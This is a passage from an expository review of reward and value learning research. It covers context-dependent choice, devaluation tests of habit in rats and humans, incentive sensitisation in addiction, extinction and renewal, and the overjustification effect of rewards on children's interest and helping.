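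Another comparison is evidence against the idea that people learn actual amounts. A 50-point option is the best in a trio that pays 50, 32 and 14 points, but second best in one that pays 86, 50 and 14. In the transfer test, participants chose it less often if they had learned about it in the second trio, as range normalisation predicts.

The simple range rule places 50 points exactly halfway between 14 and 86, but participants treated the middle option as hardly better than the worst one. They might have paid it too little attention to learn its value, but forcing them to choose it on some trials in two further experiments made no detectable difference. Raising the normalised reward to a power greater than 1 accounts for the low value of middle options. With a power of 3, for example, a halfway reward counts as 0.125 instead of 0.5. The best options in high-reward contexts also kept a small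 advantage over those in low-reward contexts, so here too people retained some information about the actual amounts. Across eight experiments with 500 participants, range normalisation consistently did better than division, and people's direct ratings of the options agreed closely with their choices.

### Expecting to compare across pairs

The participants in Bavard's 2018 experiment had no reason to expect the transfer test in which preferring B to A looks irrational. As far as they knew, their task was to choose the better symbol in each pair, so they only needed to know which one was better. In *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues tested whether people learn differently if they expect to need more information than that.

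In the first of two experiments, participants played consultants to a manufacturer of replica cars or antiques and had to learn the market prices of six items. They sampled prices from three fixed pairs for as long as they wished. One group then made decisions only about those pairs, while the other also had to choose between items from different pairs. Both groups next learned about a second set of six items under the same conditions, except that the second group now had reason to expect comparisons across pairs.

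A surprise test then presented every combination from the second set. The group that had seen mixed pairs earlier chose correctly more often. The most informative comparisons were between an item worth about 280, the better of its original pair, and two items worth about 300 and 320, each the worse of its pair. People who expected only fixed pairs tended to prefer the 280 item to both, while those who expected mixed pairs leaned slightly towards the more valuable items. The difference between the groups was clear for one comparison and borderline for the other.

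That experiment had only 46 participants after exclusions, but Juechems and colleagues repeated it online with 224 people and a preregistered analysis plan. This time the items differed in how often they paid out. The group that expected mixed pairs was again more accurate, although the overall difference was modest. This group's slider estimates of each item's value also followed the true values more closely.

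People's expectations did not fully determine what they learned. Many who had no reason to learn actual values seemed to learn them anyway, and some who had good reason did not. But the experiments suggest that people choose poorly in transfer tests partly because they learn only as much as their task requires. Someone who always has lunch at one of two cafés needs to know the best dish at each. They need to know whether the best dish at the worse café beats an ordinary one at the better café only when a colleague offers to fetch lunch from either.

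### Attention to outcomes

People might also prefer locally better options without rescaling any rewards. Suppose a person keeps a slowly fading total of the rewards seen from each option, rather than an average, and looks more often at what the chosen option paid than at what the rejected one would have paid. The better option in each pair would then build up a larger total simply because the person chose it more often and so saw more of its rewards.

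Touchard and Hayes, in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 50 students. The four pairs of options gave averages of 15 and 18 points, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. Rescaling would make the 18-point option look better than the 21-point one, but so would unequal attention. If someone looked at 90 per cent of the outcomes from the 18-point option and 60 per cent of those from the 21-point option, the first would add an average of 16.2 points per trial to its total and the second only 12.6.

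The students showed the usual bias, choosing correctly only 39 per cent of the time when the more valuable option had been the worse of its pair and the less valuable option the better of its pair. But they looked at the outcomes of rejected options almost as often as at those of chosen ones, so the imbalance that this explanation requires was largely missing. Models that mixed actual and rescaled rewards gave the best fit for 80 per cent of the students.

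Attention may still matter for some people. For about a quarter of the students, the best model combined rescaling with learning only from the outcomes they had looked at. Two students could also look equally often at rejected options but learn different amounts from them, because looking at a number isn't the same as thinking about it.

### Repeating past choices

In the worked example, participants choose B often during training because its partner is worse, and choose A rarely because its partner is better. They might later choose B over A just because they are used to choosing it. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) developed this idea with nine new tasks, completed by about 350 people, and a reanalysis of earlier data from another 350.

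Their model leaves the rewards as they are, and adds to each option's learned value a bias that depends only on past choices. When a person chooses an option, its bias moves a fraction η of the way towards 1. When the person chooses an alternative in the same context, it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0:

- chosen: new bias = old bias + η(1 − old bias)
- not chosen: new bias = old bias + η(0 − old bias)

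Over many trials, the bias towards an option settles near the proportion of times the person has chosen it. In the 11-country study, people chose the better option in each pair about 80 per cent of the time, so B would end up with a bias of about 0.8 and A with about 0.2. If 10 points again count as 1, adding the average rewards gives totals of 0.875 for B and 0.45 for A. Repetition therefore predicts the same mistake as range normalisation, without any rescaling.

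To distinguish the two, Wagner and colleagues varied how often people chose options of equal value. In a typical version, one pair of options paid out 70 and 50 per cent of the time and another paid out 70 and 20 per cent of the time. People chose the 70 per cent option more consistently in the second pair, where it was much better than its alternative. When they first had to choose between the two 70 per cent options, 73 per cent of participants took the one from the second pair. The researchers then changed the second pair's payouts to 70 and 40 per cent of the time, and showed another group the first pair 50 times and the second only 30 times. In this group, only 29 per cent took the 70 per cent option from the second pair.

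This reversal is hard to explain by rescaling alone, but it doesn't prove that repetition caused it, because seeing a pair more often also gives people more chances to learn its value. A slow learner who started from zero, with a learning rate of 0.05, would value a 70 per cent option at about 0.55 after 30 presentations and 0.65 after 50, and so would prefer the more familiar one. But when Wagner and colleagues formally compared their model with ordinary value learning and several kinds of rescaling, theirs fitted best across the data sets. They also found that people gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, even when the true values were equal. So repetition may change how valuable an option seems, as well as how readily someone picks it.

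Wagner and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data and found that whenever people favoured a losing symbol over a winning one in the transfer test, they had also chosen the losing symbol more often in training. But those losing symbols had also been better than their partners, so rescaling makes the same prediction. A result from Bavard and Palminteri's first experiment fits repetition less well. People chose the best option less consistently in trios than in pairs, so they had less practice at choosing it, yet in the transfer test they liked the best options from trios at least as much as those from pairs.

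### Working memory and habit without learned values

Wagner and colleagues add repetition to ordinary value learning. Collins goes further, with a model that combines working memory and habit but does not gradually learn values from rewards. Working memory makes correct responses more common, so habit comes to favour them too. To an observer, the person seems to have learned which responses are valuable.

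If the same account holds for symbols and money, a habit left over from training could explain a preference for B over A even if people attached no value to either option, but habit alone cannot explain all of the choices in the 2018 transfer test. Participants had chosen the better symbols about equally often in the gain and loss pairs, so their habits should have been about equally strong, yet they preferred the gain symbols. They must have kept some record of what the symbols paid. That record could have been a simple memory that one symbol won money and another lost it, rather than a gradually learned value.

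Collins's tasks are better evidence about how people learn what to do than about how they learn what an option is worth, because people in them did not compare options with rewards of different sizes. None of these experiments used the usual test for a habit, which is to make the points worthless after training and see whether people still pursue them.

### Learning from irrelevant features

A reward can also increase the value of something that did not help produce it. Nitzan Shahar and colleagues showed this in 2019 with data from 769 people choosing between pictures. The chance of a reward depended on which picture a person chose, not on its position on the screen, which determined the key that selected it. People still attached value to positions and keys. After a reward for choosing the picture on the left, they were somewhat more likely to choose the left again, even when a different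 picture was there.

The effect was weaker in people who relied more on planning. This fits the difference between planning and stored value. Someone who works out what caused a reward can disregard the key, while a stored value may attach to whatever the person did just before the reward. A preference for the left-hand key would do no harm while the better picture was on the left, but it would make the person miss rewards once that picture moved to the right.

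## Habits, cues and drugs pursued after the reward has lost its worth

Someone who keeps pressing the left-hand key may want the points it brings, or may press it without thinking of the points. Making the points worthless should show which is true. Psychologists developed this method, called the devaluation test, with rats.

### Making a reward worthless

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then repeatedly gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that causes nausea, until those rats ate far fewer pellets. Other rats got the pellets and the injections at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two. Finally, both groups went back to the lever, which now produced nothing.

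The lever must deliver no pellets during the test. If it did, a rat could learn then and there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat could press less only by combining two facts it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A rat relying on a stored value for pressing would keep pressing at the old rate for a while, because that value contains neither fact. Rats with a moderate amount of training pressed less, which means they had been pressing in order to get pellets.

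*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) recounts that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the reward had lost its worth. The usual explanation is that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit. But repetition isn't all that matters. Rats that can choose between two responses during training keep adjusting to the outcome's value even after long practice. Habits also form more readily when a reward becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses, perhaps because pressing faster earns the rat very little extra when the reward depends on time.

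Persistence doesn't always come from long practice. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training. Only the 8-day group pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. The habit account predicts that the 16-day group would keep pressing, but two days is too short for a habit to take over, so the 2-day group must have kept pressing for some other reason.

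### Tasting food on a full stomach

Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that a rat that has just eaten its fill often keeps working for food. Rigoli describes how Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, fed some of them until they were full, and then tested them all while the lever delivered no food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When the lever began to deliver food again, the full rats gave up after a few trials.

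Related experiments suggest that this isn't a habit, although it resembles one. Rats that had learned to press a lever for a sweet drink while very thirsty pressed less when they were only slightly thirsty, provided that they had drunk it before in that milder state. They did so even though no drink arrived during the test. The earlier drinking took place away from the lever, so it could have changed the rats' estimate of how much the drink was worth to them when they weren't very thirsty, but it could hardly have weakened a habit of pressing.

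Psychologists call this incentive learning. Balleine's rats had eaten the food only while hungry, and they kept valuing it as they had then. They were planning, but with an outdated value for the food. So a learner can fail a devaluation test without having formed a habit, because it has not yet learned that the outcome's value has changed. Adams and Dickinson's rats had a better chance to learn this, because they encountered the pellets several times while the aversion was forming.

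### Working for a light

Rats will also press a lever for a light that used to come before food, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. *The amygdala* describes the usual procedure, in which a second lever does nothing, so the experimenter can tell whether the rat wants the light or is just restless.

In 2005 Parkinson and colleagues tested whether rats want such a cue for itself. After the rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water, the researchers paired the sugar water with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue, although a rat that wanted the cue only as a route to sugar water should have ignored the lever. A 2008 study by Burke and colleagues supported the result. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

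Responses to cues further removed from food seem to depend less on the food's value. In a procedure called second-order conditioning, Robert Rescorla taught rats that a light came before food, and then, without food, that a tone came before the light. When he made the food unattractive, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone, apparently because they had never experienced the tone together with food.

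Rescorla's result for the light seems to conflict with Parkinson's. Rigoli reconciles them by treating a cue paired directly with food as partly a means and partly an end, so devaluing the food removes only some of the cue's value. That is plausible, but the two experiments also measured different things. Rescorla recorded how rats reacted when a cue appeared, while Parkinson's rats had to act to make it appear. Nobody has yet tested whether rats would work for Rescorla's tone after the food has lost its value, or whether the length of training matters here, as it does for lever pressing.

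Parkinson's rats valued the light for itself only in a limited sense. They did not need to want sugar water to want the light, but the light's value still depended on the two having been paired in training. The rats never saw the light followed by sickness, so nothing had changed that value. It would fade without new pairings, because rats eventually stop working for a cue that keeps appearing without food.

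Cues for unpleasant events work in much the same way. Rats avoid pressing a lever if it produces a cue that used to come before a shock. They also prefer options that produce a safety cue, which signalled that an expected shock would not come. No one has yet established whether they value the safety cue for itself or only for the safety it predicts.

### Is money an end?

Money seems to be the most familiar human case. A banknote is only paper to a baby, yet adults work and cheat for money and worry about it, and some keep accumulating it long after they have more than they could spend. Skinner would have attributed this to the many different rewards that come with money. Rigoli has suggested instead that money's value depends on the number of settings in which it brings reward, so a person who shops in several towns' markets should value it more than someone who uses a single market. He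 says that this, too, still needs systematic testing.

The equivalent of Parkinson's experiment would be to make everything money can buy worthless and see whether people still worked for money. Nobody can do that outside a laboratory. A rich man of ninety who keeps saving may value money as an end, but he may also want security, status or something to leave to his children.

The closest human evidence comes from a gambling task, cited by Rigoli, in which people avoided options whose payments came with a cue that had earlier signalled punishment. This suggests that cues can acquire a negative value in people as they do in rats, although the gamblers may still have partly expected the punishment. The result does not directly support the idea that money has become an end in itself.

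### Snacks, shocks and extra practice

Early evidence for habits in humans was promising. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, trained 31 people to press keys for M&Ms or corn chips, with a different on-screen pattern for each snack. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the keys, which no longer delivered snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were sick of, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

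De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra practice, and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, after either 2 or 33 practice trials with each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The second experiment used a loud noise in place of the shock, and the third used points. The last two, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam, followed Tricomi's procedure closely. They measured how the rate of pressing changed between the end of training and the final test:

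| Change in presses per second | Snack still wanted | Snack eaten to excess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one day | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| New York, three days | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Amsterdam, one day | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Amsterdam, three days | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

The difference between the snacks was no smaller after three days of training, even though the three-day groups had pressed about five times as often during training. It should have shrunk if the pressing had become habitual. The statistical evidence against an effect of training was only moderate, at roughly four to one in each experiment. De Wit and colleagues mention that participants in Tricomi's original study lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to interfere with planning. Those participants heard only on the first day that they didn't have to keep pressing, while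 de Wit's heard it every day.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that two later replications of the original study, one at several sites and one inside a scanner, also found no effect of extra training. But in both, most people kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day of training. The researchers who ran these studies concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds nothing.

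Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that many of these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full may want M&Ms for later. To rule this out, they replaced the snacks with money and, after training, turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Of 107 participants, 71 then pressed much less for that outcome, and most of the others pressed somewhat less. Large reductions were more common after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what the habit account predicts.

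They also found that people who rated the devalued outcome less harshly were more likely to keep pressing for it, and a reanalysis of the two earlier data sets showed the same pattern. The correlations were weak to modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, and leave most of the variation unexplained, but they cast doubt on the assumption that anyone who keeps pressing must be acting out of habit.

### Fast mistakes and a phone game

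People seem to fall back on habits when they lack time to think. Hardwick and colleagues taught people which response to give to each of four signals, in one session or over four days, and then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People with more practice gave their old responses more often, but only when they had to answer almost at once. Given slightly longer, they did as well as the others.

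Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, obtained a similar result without forcing anyone to hurry. Participants pressed keys to move a figure through a small maze. After 200 or 600 rounds, they were given a second figure, in a different colour, for which two of the keys were swapped. The test then switched unpredictably between the two figures, and participants could correct their mistakes. Those who had practised for 600 rounds were more likely than those with 200 to use the old keys for the new figure, mainly in the first second and a half. The difference had largely disappeared by the end of the three seconds allowed.

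These slips are good evidence that practice strengthens a response, but a person who presses the wrong key and corrects it a second later doesn't prefer the wrong key. Some slips may not depend on practice. In Wood and Mitchell's *Action Slips* (2025), people learned to move a joystick one way for jellybeans when the screen was green, and the other way for Pringles when it was blue. Later a picture showed them which snack to go for, and they were supposed to ignore the colour. They made more errors when the colour was paired with the other direction, but this effect was not reliably larger after 240 training trials than after 24. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome‑revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) found that extra practice made responses feel more automatic to participants but didn't make the responses harder to change.

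The best recent evidence that people go on pursuing a worthless reward comes from a phone game. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) let participants look for gold on a virtual planet whenever they liked during their daily lives. Each visit took about ten seconds and cost one unit of gold, and about one visit in three yielded 15 units, which the researchers converted into real money. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, the game displayed a message that the warehouse was full and could store no more gold until the next day.

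Visits fell to about 12 per cent of the previous day's level after short training, but only to 23 and 28 per cent in the two groups with longer training, according to estimates from the statistical model. The laboratory studies failed to find this pattern. But the result depends on the measure. Gera and colleagues had planned in advance to use an index of how much each individual adjusted, and it showed no difference between short and long training. One of the long-training groups was also already visiting less often before the warehouse filled up.

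In every group, most of the visits stopped as soon as gold was no longer worth money. So for most players gold was still a means to money, although ten days with a phone game is very short compared with a lifetime of using money.

Even ten days may be too few to form a habit. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. De Wit and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who said they always ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Their habit of many years was evidently strong enough to make them eat something unpleasant when they were in the usual place.

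Research on mice suggests how repetition might strengthen a response regardless of its value. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported on mice that learned to go left or right depending on a sound. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine release reflected how unexpected the mouse's movement was in that situation, whatever reward it brought. This signal strengthened associations between sounds and movements the mouse repeated. It could not by itself teach the mouse which movement earned a reward, so ordinary reward prediction errors had to steer learning towards the right choice. Collins's model of human learning includes a similar habit process.

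### Drugs: when wanting outgrows liking

A drug user who keeps taking a drug they no longer enjoy resembles a rat that presses a lever for pellets it will not eat. Drugs can also speed up habit formation. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that received amphetamine before they learned to press a lever for food. After the food was paired with nausea, the rats went to the food tray less often, which showed that they wanted the food less, but they pressed the lever as much as before.

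Habit alone is an unconvincing explanation of addiction, because a habit is a fixed response to a familiar situation. People who are addicted often do things they have never done before to get a drug, such as inventing a story to borrow money or finding a dealer in an unfamiliar town, which looks more like pursuing something they want very much.

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-reactive to the drug and to cues for it, a change they call incentive sensitisation. The cues then produce more and more 'wanting'. The change can last for years after the last dose. The brain systems that produce pleasure do not become more sensitive in the same way, so liking can stay the same or decline. Rigoli notes that, under this theory, the gap between 'wanting' and liking should be widest in advanced addiction.

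The Rescorla–Wagner rule could not produce such a gap between a cue's pull and the drug's pleasure. If the pleasure fell from 1 to 0.5, the cue's learned value would gradually fall to 0.5 too. Incentive sensitisation works as if something multiplied that learned value by a factor that grows with exposure to the drug. With a factor of 3, the cue's pull would be 1.5, which is 50% more than at the start, even though the drug now gives half the pleasure.

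Experiments on rats support the idea that drugs can increase the pull of cues. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge reported in 2001 that rats with past exposure to amphetamine worked harder for sugar when a sugar cue came on, though they were drug-free at the time. *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking* found that cues for alcohol had a greater effect on rats' efforts to get it after eight weeks of training than after two. A habit triggered by the cues could also explain the second result.

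Isabelle Boileau and colleagues gave ten healthy men three doses of amphetamine within a week. Further doses two weeks and a year later each released more dopamine than the first had. Some Parkinson's patients who take medicines that imitate dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, which suggests that stimulating the dopamine system can create strong wants for things other than drugs.

Brain scans of addicted people are harder to reconcile with the theory. Nora Volkow and colleagues found in 1997 that cocaine users who had recently stopped released less dopamine than other people in response to a stimulant, and felt less of a high. If their dopamine systems had become over-reactive, they should have released more. Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitisation depends on the setting. Rats show it most clearly in the place where they received the drug, and a hospital scanner is unlike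 the places where people take cocaine. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a weak response in a scanner can't count against the theory unless drug cues are present.

Another objection is that people who go on seeking drugs may be planning sensibly around their own cravings. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an attempt to devalue tobacco by letting smokers have their fill, after which the smokers still worked hard for cigarettes when they saw tobacco cues. But the smokers knew they would want to smoke again later. De Wit and colleagues also suggest that people with compulsive disorders may do badly in devaluation tests because they plan poorly rather than because their habits are unusually strong.

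These accounts are compatible. Sensitised 'wanting' could supply the goal, which the person then reaches through planning, with habit handling the familiar steps. *The Addict in Us all* gives the example of someone trying to give up a drug who habitually ends up in places where it is available. The cues she meets there then revive her desire.

### Why extinguished learning comes back

The desire can return even after the cue has led to nothing many times. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not allow for this recovery, which psychologists call renewal when it follows a change of place.

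The standard explanation, developed mostly by the psychologist Mark Bouton, is that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old in place. The animal has learned that the cue means food, and also that in this chamber no food follows it. The second lesson depends more on the surroundings than the first does. In a different chamber, little reminds the animal of the exception, so it expects food again. Some researchers explain recovery after a delay similarly, by treating the passage of time as a change of setting.

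A reminder, like a change of place, can bring back a response that had been given up. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice took about 12 sessions to learn a response for a reward and about 8 to give it up once the reward stopped. When the researchers brought back only the cue that used to accompany the reward, the mice made 7 to 10 more responses, out of a possible 30, than in their last session without it. A few free rewards together with the cue had a similar effect.

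So a person who loses interest in drug cues during treatment at a clinic may have learned mainly that the cues lead to nothing there. When she returns to the street where she used to buy the drug, she could want it as much as before. Rigoli cautions that no one has systematically studied whether acquired incentives recover in this way, since most of the evidence concerns reactions to cues, not how hard animals work to obtain them.

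Extinction can also leave part of what was learned intact. Rescorla and a colleague taught rats to fear a light that came before a shock, and then a second cue that came before the light. They then presented the light without the shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second cue.

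## Drawing for a prize: when a reward reduces interest

In most of the cases so far, rewards made people or animals more likely to seek something, and at worst the preference faded once the rewards stopped. But in 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported that children who drew to win a prize later chose to draw less than children who had never heard of the prize.

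### A certificate for drawing

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett ran their experiment at a nursery school at Stanford University, with 51 children aged between three and five. Teachers first put out felt-tip pens during free play, and only children who chose to draw with them took part. Each child then went to a separate room and drew pictures for an adult. One group had agreed to draw in order to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise after they had finished, and a third group got none. One to two weeks later the teachers put the pens out again, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of the free play each child spent drawing:

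| Group | Children | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the certificate | 18 | 8.6% |
| Got it as a surprise | 18 | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 15 | 16.7% |

The children who had drawn for the certificate now drew about half as much as the others. The surprise group received a certificate too, so the difference came from knowing about it beforehand. Psychologists call the result the overjustification effect, because the children had more reason to draw than they needed.

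Edward Deci had reported a similar result in adults in 1971. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on that work, explains that behaviourists could not account for play and exploration, which occur without outside reward. Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when people do it out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate reward.

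Deci gave 24 students a block puzzle in three sessions and paid half of them a dollar for each solution in the second session. In every session he left the room for eight minutes and timed how long they kept working on the puzzle. The paid students' average fell from 248 seconds in the first session to 199 in the third, while the unpaid students' average rose from 214 to 242. With so few students, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the nursery school experiment is the better evidence.

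### Toddlers paid for helping

A prize can also reduce children's willingness to help other people. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 36 toddlers with an adult who kept dropping things, such as a pen or a paper ball, and failing to reach them. When the toddlers handed the objects back, the adult gave some of them a cube that made a pleasing jingle when they dropped it into a machine, and told them, "For this, you get a cube." The adult thanked and praised others. With the rest, the adult took the object and carried on without a word.

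Once a toddler had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes and praise. She dropped things on nine more occasions, and the toddlers now had to leave an attractive musical toy to help her:

| Earlier response to helping | Share of later occasions on which toddlers helped |
|---|---|
| Cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| Nothing | 89% |

The toddlers who had received cubes helped on about five of the nine occasions, and those who had received nothing helped on about eight. The difference in helping between toddlers who had been praised and those who had received nothing was too small to be reliable. Most of the rewarded toddlers still helped at least sometimes, and two stopped altogether.

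Each group had 12 toddlers. The results apply only to toddlers who were already willing to help, because Warneken and Tomasello left out 18 others who did not reach five acts of helping. Thirteen of those 18 never helped, mostly because they would not leave their parent. Warneken and Tomasello accept that a reward might do some good when a child has little inclination to help.

In 1989, Richard Fabes and colleagues found that rewards also reduced later helping among older children, aged 6 to 12. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (2016), Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello tested whether 96 children would give up some of their own share to make an unfair division equal. Children who had previously received a material reward for sharing equally were less willing to do so than those who had received praise or no reward.

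A student thesis from Colombia, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), repeated the toddler experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This does little to test the original finding, because children can help less often without stopping, as most of Warneken and Tomasello's rewarded toddlers did.

### Why simple reinforcement predicts the opposite

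Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cube should make a toddler more likely to help. Suppose helping is worth 0.5 to her for its own sake, a cube adds another 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. Each rewarded act closes a fifth of the gap between the current value of helping and 1, so after five cubes the value has risen from 0.5 to about 0.84. Once the cubes stop, it falls back towards 0.5, the value for a toddler who never saw a cube, but never drops below it. After nine unrewarded acts, it is still about 0.55. The rewarded toddlers should therefore have helped at least as often as the others throughout the test.

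Adding range normalisation to the rule can make it predict a drop. If the pleasure of helping is worth 0.5 and nothing better is on offer, it counts as 1 on the rescaled range. Once a cube raises the best outcome to 1, the same pleasure counts as only 0.5, so helping without a cube seems worse than before. But the same rescaling would make drawing seem worse to the nursery children who got a surprise certificate, and they drew as much as the children who got none. To explain their behaviour, the rule would need to account for what a child expects while she is drawing.

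### Inference, autonomy or disappointment

Lepper and his colleagues based their explanation on Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out what they like by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A child who draws with no prize on offer can conclude that she likes drawing, while one who draws for a certificate may conclude instead that she drew to get it. This also explains the result for the surprise group, who didn't know about the prize while they were drawing and so couldn't have been drawing to get it.

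The theory also implies that interest can fall without a prize, if one activity appears to be a means to another. Lepper and colleagues tested this in 1982 with two drawing materials that preschool children liked equally. They told some children that they had to use one before they could use the other. These children later lost interest in the material they had to use first.

A 20-month-old probably doesn't work out her own motives in this way. Warneken and Tomasello suggest a simpler process, in which a child offered a reward comes to see the activity as merely a means to something more valuable. If so, toddlers who had been helping for its own sake began to help for the cubes, and had less reason to help once the cubes stopped.

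Deci and Richard Ryan explain the effect differently in self-determination theory, which they developed partly from the puzzle experiment. According to this theory, people need to feel that they act by their own choice (autonomy), that they can do things well (competence) and that they are connected to others. A reward can reduce people's sense of choice if it seems designed to control them, or increase their sense of competence if it shows them they have done well. Its effect on interest depends on which is stronger.

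The theory therefore predicts that other kinds of control will reduce interest too. Lepper and Greene found in 1975 that children who knew an adult was watching them through a camera while they solved puzzles were later less interested in the puzzles. The theory also predicts that praise can reduce interest. In an experiment that Ryan published in 1982, students showed less interest in a puzzle after being told that they were doing as they should than after hearing only how well they had done. Self-perception theory can explain the effect of the camera, since a child might conclude that she had worked because someone was watching, but it less easily explains the effect of a small change in the wording of praise.

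A third possibility is that people's underlying interest hasn't changed, and they are just briefly disappointed when a reward ends or want a rest from the activity. This could explain part of the toddler result, because the test came straight after the cubes and involved the same adult. It explains the nursery children's behaviour less well, because they still drew less in their ordinary classroom a week or more later. The three-year-olds in the sharing experiment might have withheld their share because a partner had stopped rewarding them, but Ulber and colleagues report that this did not explain their result.

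In 2017, Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky directly tested whether the drop in interest was temporary. In their experiments, people chose repeatedly between a task that took effort and something more relaxing, and for part of the time the researchers paid them to do the task. When the payments ended, people did less of the task at first, but soon returned to their original level or exceeded it. Goswami and Urminsky concluded that people had wanted a break. Their tasks were less enjoyable than drawing is for a keen four-year-old, so there was less interest for payment to reduce. But many experiments on the overjustification effect measured interest for only a few minutes after the reward ended, when wanting a break would look the same as losing interest.

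### The dispute over the average effect

By the 1990s there were roughly a hundred experiments, and reviewers disagreed about what they showed. Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce combined 96 of them in 1994 and concluded that, overall, rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 in 1999 and concluded that most tangible rewards, such as money and prizes, do reduce it.

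Both reviews measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the average rewarded person and the average unrewarded person, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). A *d* of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person did the activity about as much as someone at the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Deci, Koestner and Ryan obtained these averages:

| Reward | Time or choice of activity afterwards | Interest people reported |
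|---|---|---|
| Praise or positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected prize or payment | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing well | −0.28 | −0.01 |

Cameron and Pierce's results were closer to these than their conclusion suggests. They found an average effect of −0.04 on the time people later spent on an activity, but this combined a positive effect of praise (+0.38) with a negative effect of tangible rewards (−0.22). They described the harm as minimal and confined to rewards that people expected and received just for doing a task. A teacher can choose between praise and prizes, so an average over both is of little practical use.

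Deci and his colleagues also objected that Cameron and Pierce had combined interesting tasks with dull ones, since a reward cannot take away interest that a person never had. When Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce separated the two in a 2001 analysis, they found that rewards increased people's later willingness to do dull tasks. For interesting tasks, they still found a negative effect when people expected a tangible reward just for taking part or for finishing. They still disagreed with Deci's group about rewards for doing well, some of which they found harmless or helpful. The effect of these rewards may depend on the standard a person has to meet, because someone who wins a prize for beating most other people also learns that she is good at the task.

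The two sides therefore agree about the conditions in the nursery school experiment, where the children already liked drawing and expected a prize just for doing it. The effect is smaller and less consistent when researchers ask people how interested they are than when they observe what people choose. Choices are better evidence of a preference, but a temporary wish for a break affects them more easily. Deci's group found that tangible rewards tended to reduce children's interest more than college students', and that praise tended to increase children's interest less.

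Later research shows that the effect is far from universal. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy reported in 2009 that students they had paid to go to the gym eight times in a month still went more often after the payments stopped. Most of the increase came from students who had not gone regularly before and may have needed several visits to start enjoying it.

In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined data from 183 samples of people at school, at work and in other settings. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives, though intrinsic motivation mattered less when the incentives were tied directly to performance. This suggests that interest and payment can coexist, but the analysis covered how well people performed, not what they chose to do once payment ended.

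### Rewards as messages

A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet usually means it as a message. The child might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it is what his parents want him to do. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) questioned the common assumption that rewards from other people work through the same learning mechanisms as rewards from the physical environment. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) then tested whether people who teach this way expect the learner to treat rewards and punishments as reinforcement or as communication.

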